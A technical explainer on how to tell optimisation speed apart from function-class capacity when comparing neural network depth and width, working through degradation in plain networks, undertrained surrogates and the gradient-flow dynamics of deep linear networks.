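# Separating optimisation effects from representational capacity when comparing network depth and width

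## Why a faster training curve is ambiguous

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. In an ordinary network, depth is the number of layers between input and output, and width is the number of units in a layer. Engineers choose both before training starts. They usually compare choices by plotting each network's error on the training examples against the number of training steps and seeing which curve falls faster.

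One network may have a faster training curve than another because it is easier to optimise, or because it can fit functions that the other cannot fit under any setting of its weights. Changing the depth or width usually changes both, and a plot of the two curves does not separate their effects.

### Layers, loss and learning rate

A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of offsets b, giving Wx + b. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. A very common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result feeds the next layer. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the theory, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) define depth as the number of weight matrices and width as the size of the largest layer between input and output.

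Without activations, the extra layers would add no representational capacity. Two layers would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single layer with different weights and a different bias. The same holds for any number of layers, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

The function class of an architecture is the set of input-to-output functions that it can represent with some setting of its weights. Capacity means how rich that class is, regardless of how quickly training finds a good function inside it. Capacity is also distinct from the number of parameters (weights and offsets together). For example, with ten inputs and one output, a network of depth 3 and width 200 has 42,601 parameters, and one of depth 6 and width 100 has 41,601, but their function classes differ and neither obviously contains the other.

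The training loss L is the average, over the examples, of a penalty for wrong outputs, such as the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights w slightly in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. As the step size shrinks towards zero, gradient descent becomes the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). Theorists like this version, called gradient flow, because it is often easier to solve than the stepwise one.

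How fast gradient descent lowers the loss depends on the shape of the loss surface. If there is a single weight w and the loss is ½λw², the gradient is λw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. A bowl-shaped loss in many weights behaves this way along each of its principal directions, each with its own curvature λ; these curvatures are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. The same learning rate applies to every direction, and if η exceeds 2/λ for the steepest one, the weights overshoot further at every step and training diverges. A rate small enough to prevent this can make progress along the flattest direction very slow.

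The condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, measures this mismatch. For a loss of this kind, Zhao gives the classical guarantee that, with η equal to one over the largest eigenvalue, the excess of the loss over its minimum after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its initial value. After fifty steps, this bound is about half a per cent of the initial excess for κ = 10 and about 60 per cent for κ = 100. Neural network losses are not bowls, so the guarantee does not carry over to them in general, though something close to it holds in special cases.

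### Floor plus gap

On a given set of examples, every function class has a lowest training loss that it allows. Call this the floor. The optimisation gap is the amount by which the network's current loss exceeds it:

training loss at step t = floor of the function class + optimisation gap at step t

Jiao and colleagues call the second term the optimisation error and define it as the loss of the network that the algorithm returns, minus the infimum of the loss over the whole class. The definition uses an infimum because a class may approach its floor without reaching it. They also define an approximation error, which is how far the class's best function falls short of the best possible predictor for the whole population, and a statistical error, which comes from having only a finite sample. Both of these concern performance on new data, while a training curve involves only the floor and the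 gap.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for every network, data set and algorithm. It is useful because the floor depends only on the architecture and the examples, while the gap also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate, the algorithm and the number of steps.

An invented example shows how much trouble this can cause. Networks S (shallow) and D (deep) both start at a loss of 1.0. S has a floor of 0.20 and halves its gap every 10 steps, so its loss is 0.20 + 0.80 × 2^(−t/10). D has a floor of 0.05 and halves its gap every 20 steps, so its loss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 2^(−t/20). If a researcher fixes a target loss and counts steps, the outcome depends on the target:

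| Target training loss | Steps for S | Steps for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.22 | 53 | 50 |
| 0.19 | never | 55 |

The curves cross just after step 48, at a loss of about 0.228, so the shallow network appears to train faster if training stops above that loss and slower if it stops below. S closes its gap twice as fast as D throughout training. In terms of the guarantee above, S's rate corresponds to a condition number of about 15 and D's to about 29. At step 60, D has the lower loss, 0.169 against 0.213, because the lowest loss it can reach is lower, but its remaining gap is more than nine times as large as S's.

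The floors of real networks are generally unknown. Training for a very long time may not reveal them, because a curve that has reached its floor looks the same as one in a slow stretch. Computing them exactly is generally infeasible, because minimising the loss of a general neural network is NP-hard, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) note in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. The exception is when both networks can fit every training example, as large networks often can. Both floors are zero in that case, and the entire loss is gap. Even then, capacity may matter indirectly, since a richer class may offer a good fit closer to the starting weights.

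Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, describe an "obvious hurdle" to isolating the effect of depth on optimisation. If a deeper network trains faster on some data set, depth may have accelerated optimisation, or the shallower network may lack the representational power to reach the same training loss. The second explanation is plausible because deep networks can compute some functions exactly that much shallower networks cannot approximate well, even with exponentially many units.

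### When one class contains the other

If the function class of D, the bigger network, contains that of S, the floor of D is no higher than the floor of S. So if D has the higher loss at step t, it must also have the larger gap, and the result is evidence about training even if neither floor has been measured. If D has the lower loss, the result is ambiguous, because D could have a lower floor, a smaller gap, or both.

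Smaller networks are often nested inside larger ones. A wide network contains a narrower one of the same depth, since the weights of the surplus units can be set to zero, as Jiao and colleagues note. For depth, one can copy the shallow network and make each added layer an identity map, which passes its input through unchanged. This is easy with ReLU, because the previous activation's outputs are never negative and so a further ReLU leaves them as they are.

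*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) trained "plain" convolutional networks, which are simple stacks of layers, with depths of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Each network had the same widths (16, 32 and 64 filters in three successive stages), so the extra layers of a deeper network could in principle all have passed their input through unchanged. Every network was trained for 64,000 steps with a starting learning rate of 0.1. The 56-layer network ended with higher training error than the 20-layer one. A 110-layer plain network stayed above 60 per cent error, where random guessing gives 90 per cent.

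Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem. They concluded from the nesting of the function classes that a solution at least as good as the shallow one existed, but the training procedure did not find it. Overfitting could not explain the problem, since the higher error was on the training examples. The same thing happened on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images. A plain network of 34 layers had higher training error than one of 18 throughout the run, and its error on held-out images was 28.54 per cent against 27.94. Tripling the number of steps did not remove the problem. They then added shortcut connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had the lower held-out error, at 25.03 per cent against 27.88 for 18 layers. This comparison is harder to interpret, however, because a shortcut changes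 the function class as well as the training.

The argument has a small gap. These runs also used weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, and the identity layers in the copied solution have weights that add to this penalty. This probably does not matter much, because the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs. Li and colleagues point out that under batch normalisation the overall size of the weights does not affect what the network computes. The added layers could therefore have had tiny weights and a tiny penalty.

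Li and colleagues also supply numbers for a very similar comparison. They took residual networks for CIFAR-10, removed the shortcuts and trained the result for 300 epochs (passes through the data). For the 56-layer network they tried two starting learning rates:

| Layers | Starting rate | Training loss | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.56% | 8.18% |
| 56 | 0.1 | 0.192 | 6.49% | 13.31% |
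| 56 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.70% | 10.83% |

The two 56-layer runs share a function class, so they have the same floor. The 0.168 difference between their training losses is therefore entirely a difference in optimisation gap, and the run at rate 0.1 was at least that far above the floor. At the lower rate, the 56-layer network's training loss matches that of the 20-layer network. This supports He and colleagues on the cause of the degradation, and makes it look less like a fixed property of deep plain networks, at least on this data set and with this longer schedule. The 56-layer network's test error is still more than two points worse, but that concerns generalisation, which the floor-plus-gap split does not cover.

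It is still unclear why the deep plain networks train badly. He and colleagues found that gradients kept healthy sizes under batch normalisation, so they thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause and conjectured that deep plain networks might have exponentially low convergence rates. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) compares three families of image network over a range of depths, all with batch normalisation. In the VGG family, which are plain stacks, accuracy flattens beyond 16 layers, the training loss falls less and less steadily, and the gradients shrink markedly in the deeper versions. Like He and colleagues, the study blames optimisation difficulty, at least partly, but it points to shrinking gradients as the mechanism. An accuracy plateau is weaker evidence of optimisation difficulty than a higher training loss, because the nested-class argument applies only to training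 loss.

### Undertraining that looks like a lack of capacity

The opposite mistake is to blame the function class for a shortfall that more training would remove. Bian and Xie (2026) report a case from their own work in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*. They study how to minimise functions whose values each come from a compute-intensive simulation, with no derivatives available. A small neural network, the surrogate, learns from the points the solver has already visited and proposes new ones. The solver keeps a proposal only if it lowers the true function by enough.

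An earlier version of the paper used surrogates with one hidden layer of width 3n, where n is the number of variables, and trained each for 300 iterations. With this setup, the method solved 75 of 117 benchmark instances to high accuracy. Py-BOBYQA, a released solver that fits quadratic models instead of neural networks, solved 103. The shortfall of 28 could easily have been read as a limit on what so small a network can represent, or as a limit of using network surrogates at all.

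Bian and Xie then varied width and training length on thirteen test problems with n = 8, using hidden layers of n, 3n, 6n and 12n units (8, 24, 48 and 96). At 300 iterations, the solver solved 6 of the 13 problems at every width, the same number as with no network. At 900 iterations, it solved 8, 9 and 9 problems at widths 3n, 6n and 12n. They concluded that convergence, rather than capacity, was the binding constraint. On the full benchmark, moving to width 6n and 900 iterations raised the number of problems solved from 75 to 84, which removed about a third of the shortfall.

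The result at 300 iterations would not have been enough to show this. The four widths would score the same if capacity were irrelevant, but a wider network with a lower floor and a larger gap could also match a narrower one. The comparison at width 3n is more informative because only the training length changes. Both runs have the same function class, so the two additional problems must come from the training. The evidence is still modest. Thirteen problems is a small number, the differences are of one or two problems, and the score counts problems that the solver finished with the surrogate's help, which only indirectly reflects the surrogate's training loss.

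### Two devices and a second confound

A network's function class depends on its architecture, not on how long or at what learning rate it is trained. Comparing ordinary networks of different depths or widths therefore changes the function class, so theorists have turned to two special kinds of network that keep it fixed.

Arora and colleagues chose linear networks, which have no activation functions. The layers multiply into one matrix, so if no hidden layer is too narrow, networks of every depth can represent the same functions and have the same lowest achievable loss. Any difference between their loss curves is then a difference in how far they are from that minimum. The other approach keeps the activations and lets the width grow without limit. Under a suitable scaling, training then depends on a fixed kernel, a measure of similarity between pairs of inputs known as the neural tangent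 kernel. For squared loss, its eigenvalues determine how fast each part of the error shrinks, and in some cases the space of functions is also the same at every depth. But as Zhao stresses, a fixed kernel means fixed features, so this limit excludes feature learning.

Neither device controls for the learning rate. The largest rate at which a network can train stably depends on the curvature of its loss, which changes with depth and width, so training two networks at the same rate is not necessarily a fair comparison. Li and colleagues found that a tenfold change in rate altered the training loss as much as going from 20 layers to 56. Arora and colleagues discounted one of their own plots, in which deeper linear networks converged faster, because they had trained every network at a rate of 0.001 without tuning it for each one.

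## How linear networks add layers without adding functions

A depth-N linear network multiplies its input x, a list of d numbers, by N weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions in between. Arora and colleagues also leave out the offsets, so the output is the list of k numbers

W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x

The k × d product W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁ is called the end-to-end matrix, and it determines the function the network computes. When N = 1, W is the single weight matrix and the network is an ordinary linear model.

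Let ℓ(W) be the training loss of the one-layer model with matrix W. A deep linear network with the same end-to-end matrix gives the same outputs, so it has the same loss:

L(W₁, …, W_N) = ℓ(W_N ⋯ W₁)

The two training problems differ only in that one uses a product of matrices and the other a single matrix, so any difference in speed comes from this change and the starting weights and learning rate that go with it.

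This argument requires the hidden layers to be wide enough. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any factor. A hidden layer of width n therefore limits W to rank at most n. A matrix with k rows and d columns can have any rank up to the smaller of k and d, so a hidden layer narrower than that shrinks the function class and may raise the lowest achievable loss. If every hidden layer is at least that wide, the network can still represent every such matrix. When k is the smaller number, for example, we can put W in the first k rows of W₁, fill the rest with zeros, and let each later layer pass the first k outputs on unchanged.

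A linear network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs can represent every linear map between them if each hidden layer has at least 10 units. A hidden layer of width 5 would exclude every matrix of rank 6 or more. With one output, a single hidden unit per layer is enough, and Arora and colleagues used such layers in most of their linear experiments. In one test on a nonlinear image classifier, they replaced a 3136 × 512 weight matrix with the product of a 3136 × 512 and a 512 × 512 matrix, which does not change the function class.

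The extra layers do change the shape of the loss surface. With one input, one output and a single layer, the loss ℓ(w) = ½(w − 1)² is convex. With two layers, it becomes ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², which is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, so it is not convex. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, prove that the loss is non-convex for any ℓ that does not reach its minimum at W = 0. At the origin, where all the weights are zero, the gradient of L is zero even though L is not at its minimum.

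### Deriving the motion of the end-to-end matrix

Let G be the gradient of ℓ at the current W, written as a k × d matrix. Under gradient flow, the one-layer model obeys dW/dt = −G. Arora and colleagues prove the corresponding equation for a deep network as their main theorem, and Cohen and Razin give a slightly simpler derivation for square weight matrices.

Pick a layer j. Let Aⱼ be the product of the layers above it and Bⱼ the product of the layers below it, with the identity matrix standing in where there are none. Then W = AⱼWⱼBⱼ. A small change Δ in Wⱼ changes W by AⱼΔBⱼ, and the chain rule gives

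dWⱼ/dt = −AⱼᵀGBⱼᵀ

Now compare neighbouring layers. Multiply the equation for layer j + 1 by Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ on the left, and the equation for layer j by Wⱼᵀ on the right. Because Aⱼ = Aⱼ₊₁Wⱼ₊₁ and Bⱼ₊₁ = WⱼBⱼ, both right-hand sides become −AⱼᵀGBⱼ₊₁ᵀ. Therefore

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ(dWⱼ₊₁/dt) = (dWⱼ/dt)Wⱼᵀ

Adding its own transpose to each side produces the time derivative of Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ on the left and of WⱼWⱼᵀ on the right. These two matrices change at the same rate, so their difference never changes:

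Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ = constant

The gradient G cancels, so this holds for every differentiable loss and every data set. In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, the constant is w₂² − w₁², so training moves the pair of weights along a hyperbola.

Weights are balanced when this difference is zero for every pair of adjacent layers. If they start balanced, gradient flow keeps them balanced. Cohen and Razin note that balanced weights can represent every linear map, so assuming balance does not reduce capacity.

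Balance ties the layers together through their singular value decompositions. Any matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors (the left and right singular vectors) and S is diagonal with non-negative entries (the singular values). In these terms WⱼWⱼᵀ = UⱼSⱼ²Uⱼᵀ and Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = Vⱼ₊₁Sⱼ₊₁²Vⱼ₊₁ᵀ. If the two are equal, adjacent layers have the same singular values, and one can choose the decompositions so that Vⱼ₊₁ = Uⱼ. Inside the product, each Vⱼ₊₁ᵀ then meets a Uⱼ and the two cancel. This leaves

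W = U_N Sᴺ V₁ᵀ

so the singular values of W are the N-th powers of those of a single layer. The same cancellation gives AⱼAⱼᵀ = (WWᵀ)^((N−j)/N) and BⱼᵀBⱼ = (WᵀW)^((j−1)/N). A fractional power of such a matrix raises its eigenvalues to that power and keeps its eigenvectors, and the power 0 gives the identity.

Finally, the product rule says that dW/dt is the sum over j of Aⱼ(dWⱼ/dt)Bⱼ. Substituting the layer gradients and then the fractional powers gives the end-to-end equation:

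dW/dt = − Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((N−j)/N) · G · (WᵀW)^((j−1)/N), with j running from 1 to N

For N = 1 this reduces to dW/dt = −G. For N = 2 it is dW/dt = −(WWᵀ)^½G − G(WᵀW)^½. The equation does not contain the individual layers or the hidden widths, though the widths can have effects under other starting conditions.

### The update as a preconditioner

The right-hand side is linear in G, so the deep network trains like a one-layer model whose gradient is multiplied by a matrix, called a preconditioner, before each step. The preconditioner depends on the current value of W.

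Its eigenvalues are explicit. Let W have singular values σᵣ with left and right singular vectors uᵣ and vᵣ, and split G into components along the matrices uᵣvₛᵀ. Training multiplies the component along uᵣvₛᵀ by

σᵣ^(2(N−1)/N) + σᵣ^(2(N−2)/N) σₛ^(2/N) + … + σₛ^(2(N−1)/N)

For N = 2, the multiplier is σᵣ + σₛ. If W has singular values 4 and 1, the four multipliers are 8, 5, 5 and 2, whereas in a one-layer model all four are 1. If σᵣ and σₛ are both zero, the multiplier is zero and gradient flow cannot move W in the corresponding direction. None of the multipliers is negative, so the loss never rises under gradient flow.

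Arora and colleagues note that it seems odd for an optimiser's steps to depend on its current location. They explain that weights usually start near zero, so W is also roughly the total movement so far, and the preconditioner speeds up movement in directions that training has already taken. They compare this to momentum, which adds a fraction of past steps to the current one.

### The case of one output

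With a single output, W is a row of d numbers with length ‖W‖. It has one non-zero singular value, ‖W‖, and one matching direction, W itself. The eigenvalues then take only two values, and the equation becomes

dW/dt = −‖W‖^(2−2/N) · (G + (N − 1) · G∥)

where G∥ is the part of G that points along W. The factor in front acts as a learning rate that grows with the length of W. Inside the brackets, the part of the gradient along W counts N times and the part perpendicular to it counts once.

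If W = (2, 0) and G = (1, 1), the part of G along W is (1, 0) and the perpendicular part is (0, 1). The table gives the vector that replaces G in the update, for this W and a much shorter one.

| Depth N | W = (2, 0) | W = (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| 3 | (7.6, 2.5) | (0.14, 0.05) |

The N = 2 entry can be checked on a network with one hidden unit. Balanced weights for W = (2, 0) are W₁ = (√2, 0) and w₂ = √2. The gradient for W₁ is w₂G = (√2, √2), and the gradient for w₂ is the inner product of G and W₁, which is √2. By the product rule, w₂W₁ changes in proportion to √2 · (√2, √2) + √2 · (√2, 0) = (4, 2).

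Much of the difference between the rows is in the overall size of the step, which a one-layer model could match at that moment by changing its learning rate. A fixed learning rate cannot reproduce the tilt towards W, which is 2 to 1 at depth 2 and 3 to 1 at depth 3. It also cannot reproduce the way the step's scale changes as W grows. The same depth enlarges the step when W has length 2 and shrinks it when W has length 0.1. Whether these effects help depends on the loss, and the measured results are mixed.

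### Why no added penalty reproduces the update

A regulariser is an extra term R(W) in the loss, such as weight decay. Arora and colleagues prove that, for one output and N > 2, no regulariser can make a one-layer model take the deep network's steps if the gradient of ℓ is continuous near W = 0 and is not zero there. Let F(W) be the vector that replaces G in the single-output equation. Under these conditions, no function of W has F as its gradient, so ℓ + R does not for any R. The deep network's steps are still gradients, but of L with respect to the layer weights.

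The proof uses the fact that the line integral of a gradient field around any closed curve is zero, because the underlying function returns to its starting value. So to show that F is not a gradient field, it is enough to find one closed curve around which its line integral is not zero.

Let e be the unit vector along the gradient of ℓ at W = 0, and pick two radii r < R. The curve has four pieces. It runs straight from −Re to −re, follows a half-circle of radius r round to re, runs straight out to Re, and returns to −Re along a half-circle of radius R. Suppose for the moment that the gradient of ℓ is equal to e everywhere. On the straight pieces W is parallel to e, so the N-fold amplification applies in full. With p = 3 − 2/N, each straight piece contributes (N/p)(Rᵖ − rᵖ). On the half-circles the direction of travel is perpendicular to W, so the amplified part contributes nothing, and the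 two arcs give 2rᵖ and −2Rᵖ. The total is

(2N/p − 2)(Rᵖ − rᵖ)

The first bracket is 4/7 for N = 3 and positive for every larger N. The real gradient is not constant, but it gets arbitrarily close to its value at W = 0 as W approaches 0. Arora and colleagues shrink the curve until the error from treating the gradient as constant is smaller than the total above, so the total for the real gradient cannot be zero either.

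For N = 2 the bracket is zero and the argument fails. Arora and colleagues give a counterexample in which ℓ(W) = WUᵀ for a fixed row vector U, and F is the gradient of ‖W‖ · WUᵀ. For the squared loss ½‖W − D‖² with a fixed target D, F is also a gradient, that of ⅔‖W‖³ − ‖W‖ · WDᵀ. But if the squared loss is steeper in some directions than in others, F is not a gradient even at depth 2.

The theorem excludes added penalties, but it leaves room for other simple descriptions of the update. One candidate is a mirror flow, in which a fixed convex function Φ sets the geometry and training obeys d(∇Φ(W))/dt = −G. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the balanced depth-2 update is not a mirror flow, but becomes one after a change of time scale. With Z = W/√‖W‖, which is the gradient of ⅔‖W‖^(3/2), the single-output equation for N = 2 turns into

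dZ/dt = −√‖W‖ · G

The amplification along W is gone, and only a change of speed remains. In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) prove that if the loss is convex, has a minimiser, and starts below its value at W = 0, the flow never reaches the singular point W = 0 and the loss falls to its minimum. For the squared loss, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, use the change of variable Z = W/‖W‖^(1−1/N), which works at every depth. So with one output, a balanced linear network follows the path of a mirror flow on the one-layer model, at a speed that varies with ‖W‖.

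### What happens when the steps are not tiny

The end-to-end equation assumes infinitely small steps and balanced weights. Reading the preconditioner as a kind of momentum also requires a start near zero.

Real gradient descent steps have a finite size, so the equation only approximates them. In the two-layer example with W = (2, 0), one step at learning rate 0.1 changes W by (−0.38, −0.18), where the equation gives (−0.40, −0.20). The discrepancy is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so at 0.01 it drops to about one per cent of the step or less. Arora and colleagues checked the equation on a regression data set of 2,565 gas-sensor readings with 128 features each. They trained linear networks of depth 2 and 3 by ordinary gradient descent, and one-layer models with the matching preconditioners. The loss curves nearly coincided for both squared loss and fourth-power loss.

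Finite steps also disturb the balance between layers. In the same example, the step at rate 0.1 leaves w₂² at 1.62 and ‖W₁‖² at 1.64, though they started equal. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, derives exact formulas for how the imbalance changes in small models. For two single weights x and y with loss ½(xy − 1)², one step at learning rate a multiplies x² − y² by 1 − a²r², where r = xy − 1 is the current error. Unless the steps are very large, they therefore push the two weights towards balance. When one layer is a vector, the formula has a second term, which is positive whenever the error and that layer point in different directions. This term causes the entire 0.02 imbalance in the example.

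At larger learning rates, the drift is no longer a small correction. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, study linear networks that learn a fixed target matrix, with one layer starting at zero and the others at a small multiple of the identity. At the balanced minimum, the curvature associated with a target singular value σ is Nσ^(2−2/N), and the stability threshold is a learning rate of 2 divided by this curvature. They prove that just above the threshold, the gap between the layers' squared singular values shrinks at every step. Below it, training may settle at an unbalanced minimum. Above it, the loss oscillates and the end-to-end equation no longer describes training well, even though the weights are approaching the balance it assumes.

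Convergence proofs that cover finite step sizes tend to require very small ones. Cohen and Razin quote a guarantee for the squared loss with whitened inputs (uncorrelated and with unit variance). It requires the starting loss to be lower than the loss of every matrix whose smallest singular value is at most some margin δ. For N = 3, a target of norm 1 and δ = 0.5, it allows a learning rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and an initial imbalance of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. These conditions are sufficient but probably far from necessary. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021), which also proves convergence for positive step sizes, remarks that a large constant step seems to work fastest in practice and that keeping the imbalance as small as possible does not seem crucial.

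### What happens when the start is unbalanced or far from zero

When the layers are not balanced, the end-to-end matrix alone does not determine how it changes during training. Take W = (2, 0) and G = (1, 1) again, in a two-layer network with one hidden unit. Balanced layers give the step (4, 2). If instead w₂ = 2 and W₁ = (1, 0), the step is (5, 4), and if w₂ = 1 and W₁ = (2, 0), it is (5, 1). All three networks have the same depth and width and compute the same function, yet their end-to-end matrices move in different directions. Gradient flow does not remove this difference, because the imbalance w₂² − ‖W₁‖² keeps its starting value. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) describes the space of weights as split into separate sets, one for each value of the imbalance, and no trajectory leaves its set. Researchers who ignore how the initial weights are divided between layers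 could therefore mistake an effect of initialisation for an effect of depth.

Small random initial weights are a partial remedy, because their imbalance is small and stays constant while the weights grow, so it matters less over time. For networks with one output, Watanabe and colleagues give the preconditioner for any initialisation and show that near balance its relative error is of order ε/s², where ε is the imbalance and s = ‖W‖^(1/N) is the typical size of a layer. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the error is about 1% at s = 0.1 and 0.01% at s = 1. The equation is therefore least accurate at the start of training.

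Weight decay also helps to balance the layers. If every layer also shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, the calculation by Arora and colleagues still holds, and any initial imbalance decays exponentially. Weight decay adds a term to the end-to-end equation that shrinks W at N times that rate. But the penalised objective changes with depth, so the result that the minimum is the same at every depth applies only to the loss without the penalty.

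When the weights start near zero and N ≥ 2, the preconditioner is also close to zero, so training begins slowly. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the time the weights take to move away from zero grows like log(1/s₀) at depth 2 and like 1/s₀^(N−2) at greater depths, where s₀ is the initial scale of the weights. For s₀ = 0.01, ignoring constants, this time is about 5 at depth 2, 100 at depth 3 and 10,000 at depth 4.

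One way round this is to start every layer at or near the identity matrix. Identity layers are exactly balanced, so the end-to-end equation still holds. However, the comparison with momentum is weaker, because W now reflects the initial weights as well as the movement made in training, and the preconditioner also favours directions that came from those weights. The order of learning can also change. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, describe how networks that start near zero learn the singular values of the input-output relation one at a time, from largest to smallest, with long flat stretches in the loss between them. Networks that start away from zero converge faster and learn all the singular values at once.

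## When depth speeds up training in linear networks

The end-to-end equation does not determine whether the preconditioner that extra layers create speeds up training. Since 2013, theorists have reported that depth slows training slightly, that it speeds up training for some losses, and that it does so under squared loss too if the task is hard enough. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the loss, data, starting weights and learning rate that each group chose.

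### Squared loss, one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations exactly for squared loss and whitened inputs. They took the singular value decomposition of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. Each singular value s is the strength of one mode, a link between an input pattern and an output pattern. The modes do not interact if the singular vectors of the starting weights line up with those of this matrix and from each layer to the next.

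Let u be the strength of one mode in the network's end-to-end matrix. It should end at s. If every layer starts with the same share of the mode, gradient flow gives

du/dt = N u^(2−2/N) (s − u)

where N is the number of weight matrices. (Saxe and colleagues count layers of units, so their number is larger by one.) For N = 1, u approaches s exponentially and every mode closes its gap at the same rate. For N = 2 the curve is S-shaped, and the time to get from u₀ to u is

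t = (1/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Starting from u₀ = 0.001 in a two-layer model, a mode with s = 4 is half learned after about 1.04 units of time and a mode with s = 1 after about 3.45. In a one-layer model both take 0.69. The second layer therefore delays learning, and the delay is longest for weak modes.

The factor N in the equation makes deep networks look very fast. Moving u from 0.1 to 0.9 with s = 1 takes 2.2 units of time with one layer and about 0.13 with a hundred. Saxe and colleagues show that this time falls to zero as N grows, but they point out that the result depends on infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the largest stable learning rate shrinks roughly as 1/N, because the curvature at the minimum is N s^(2−2/N), and this cancels the advantage. The factor u^(2−2/N) remains, and it makes deep networks learn slowly while u is tiny.

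The next table applies their equation to a mode with s = 1. It shows approximately how many steps u takes to reach 0.9 when each network's learning rate is 0.1 divided by its curvature at the minimum.

| Starting strength u₀ | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23 | 91 | 299 | 10,080 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 44 | 60 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 22 | 25 | 31 |

Depth slows training in every row. The delay is roughly proportional to s/u₀, although, as Saxe and colleagues emphasise, it stays finite however deep the network is. Starting from 0.001, the infinitely deep network takes over a hundred times as long to train as the two-layer one.

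They checked the prediction on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 50,000 training images. Their linear networks had between 2 and 99 weight matrices and hidden layers of 1,000 units, and each mode started at 0.001. They tried twenty learning rates at every depth and kept the one that trained fastest. As depth grew, the number of steps to a fixed training error levelled off, and the best learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Each step takes more computation in a deeper network, which the step counts don't include.

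The length of this delay depends on the starting weights. When Saxe and colleagues used random weights scaled to preserve the length of a typical signal, learning time kept growing with depth. When they used random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, learning time stayed flat. A product of many random Gaussian matrices preserves length only on average. It stretches a few directions greatly and shrinks nearly all the others, so most modes start close to zero, as in the top row of the table. The singular values of a product of orthogonal matrices all equal 1. The difference in learning time was modest at about six layers and much larger beyond that. In networks with one unit per layer, the slow-down can be exponential in depth.

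### Losses steeper than squared error

Arora and colleagues looked at regression with the loss |error|^q/q, where q is an even number. Squared loss is the case q = 2, and the literature usually calls the family ℓp losses. Their example has two training points: the input (1, 0) with target y₁ and the input (0, 1) with target y₂. A one-layer model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and each weight affects only one of the errors Δᵢ = wᵢ − yᵢ. A gradient step is

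Δᵢ ← Δᵢ(1 − ηΔᵢ^(q−2))

If a weight starts near zero, its error converges only if the learning rate η is below 2/yᵢ^(q−2), where yᵢ is the weight's target and q is the exponent of the loss. For squared loss (q = 2), the limit is 2 whatever the targets are. For q = 4, the larger target sets the limit for both weights because they share a learning rate. With y₁ = 1,000 and y₂ = 1, η must stay below two millionths, and even at that limit the second error takes about 25 million steps to fall from 1 to 0.1.

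A second layer couples the two weights because it multiplies the whole gradient by ‖W‖. As w₁ approaches 1,000, so does ‖W‖, and w₂ moves a thousand times faster than it would with one layer at the same learning rate. The weight w₁ stays near 1,000 because its gradient shrinks with the cube of its error.

Arora and colleagues derive a bound from this for q = 4 and N = 2. Let ε₁ be the starting size of w₁, with w₂ starting smaller in proportion to its target. They set η = 1/(2ε₁y₁²), which takes w₁ to its target in one step. After that, w₂ moves at an effective rate of 1/(2ε₁y₁), at least y₁/(4ε₁) times what the one-layer model allows. With ε₁ = 0.01 and the targets above, the speed-up is 25,000-fold, and reducing the second error takes about a thousand steps.

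This bound applies to a one-layer model with the preconditioner attached, and an actual two-layer network could not take that first step. Balanced layers with a product of 0.01 each have size 0.1. The step would move both to about 5,000, making their product 25 million when the target is 1,000. Keeping the layers stable requires η to be of the order of 1/y₁³, which brings the effective rate for w₂ to the order of 1/y₁², the same as in the plain one-layer model. By this rough estimate, a real two-layer network gains only a small constant factor in the example. The example shows why the loss matters, but experiments give stronger evidence that depth can help.

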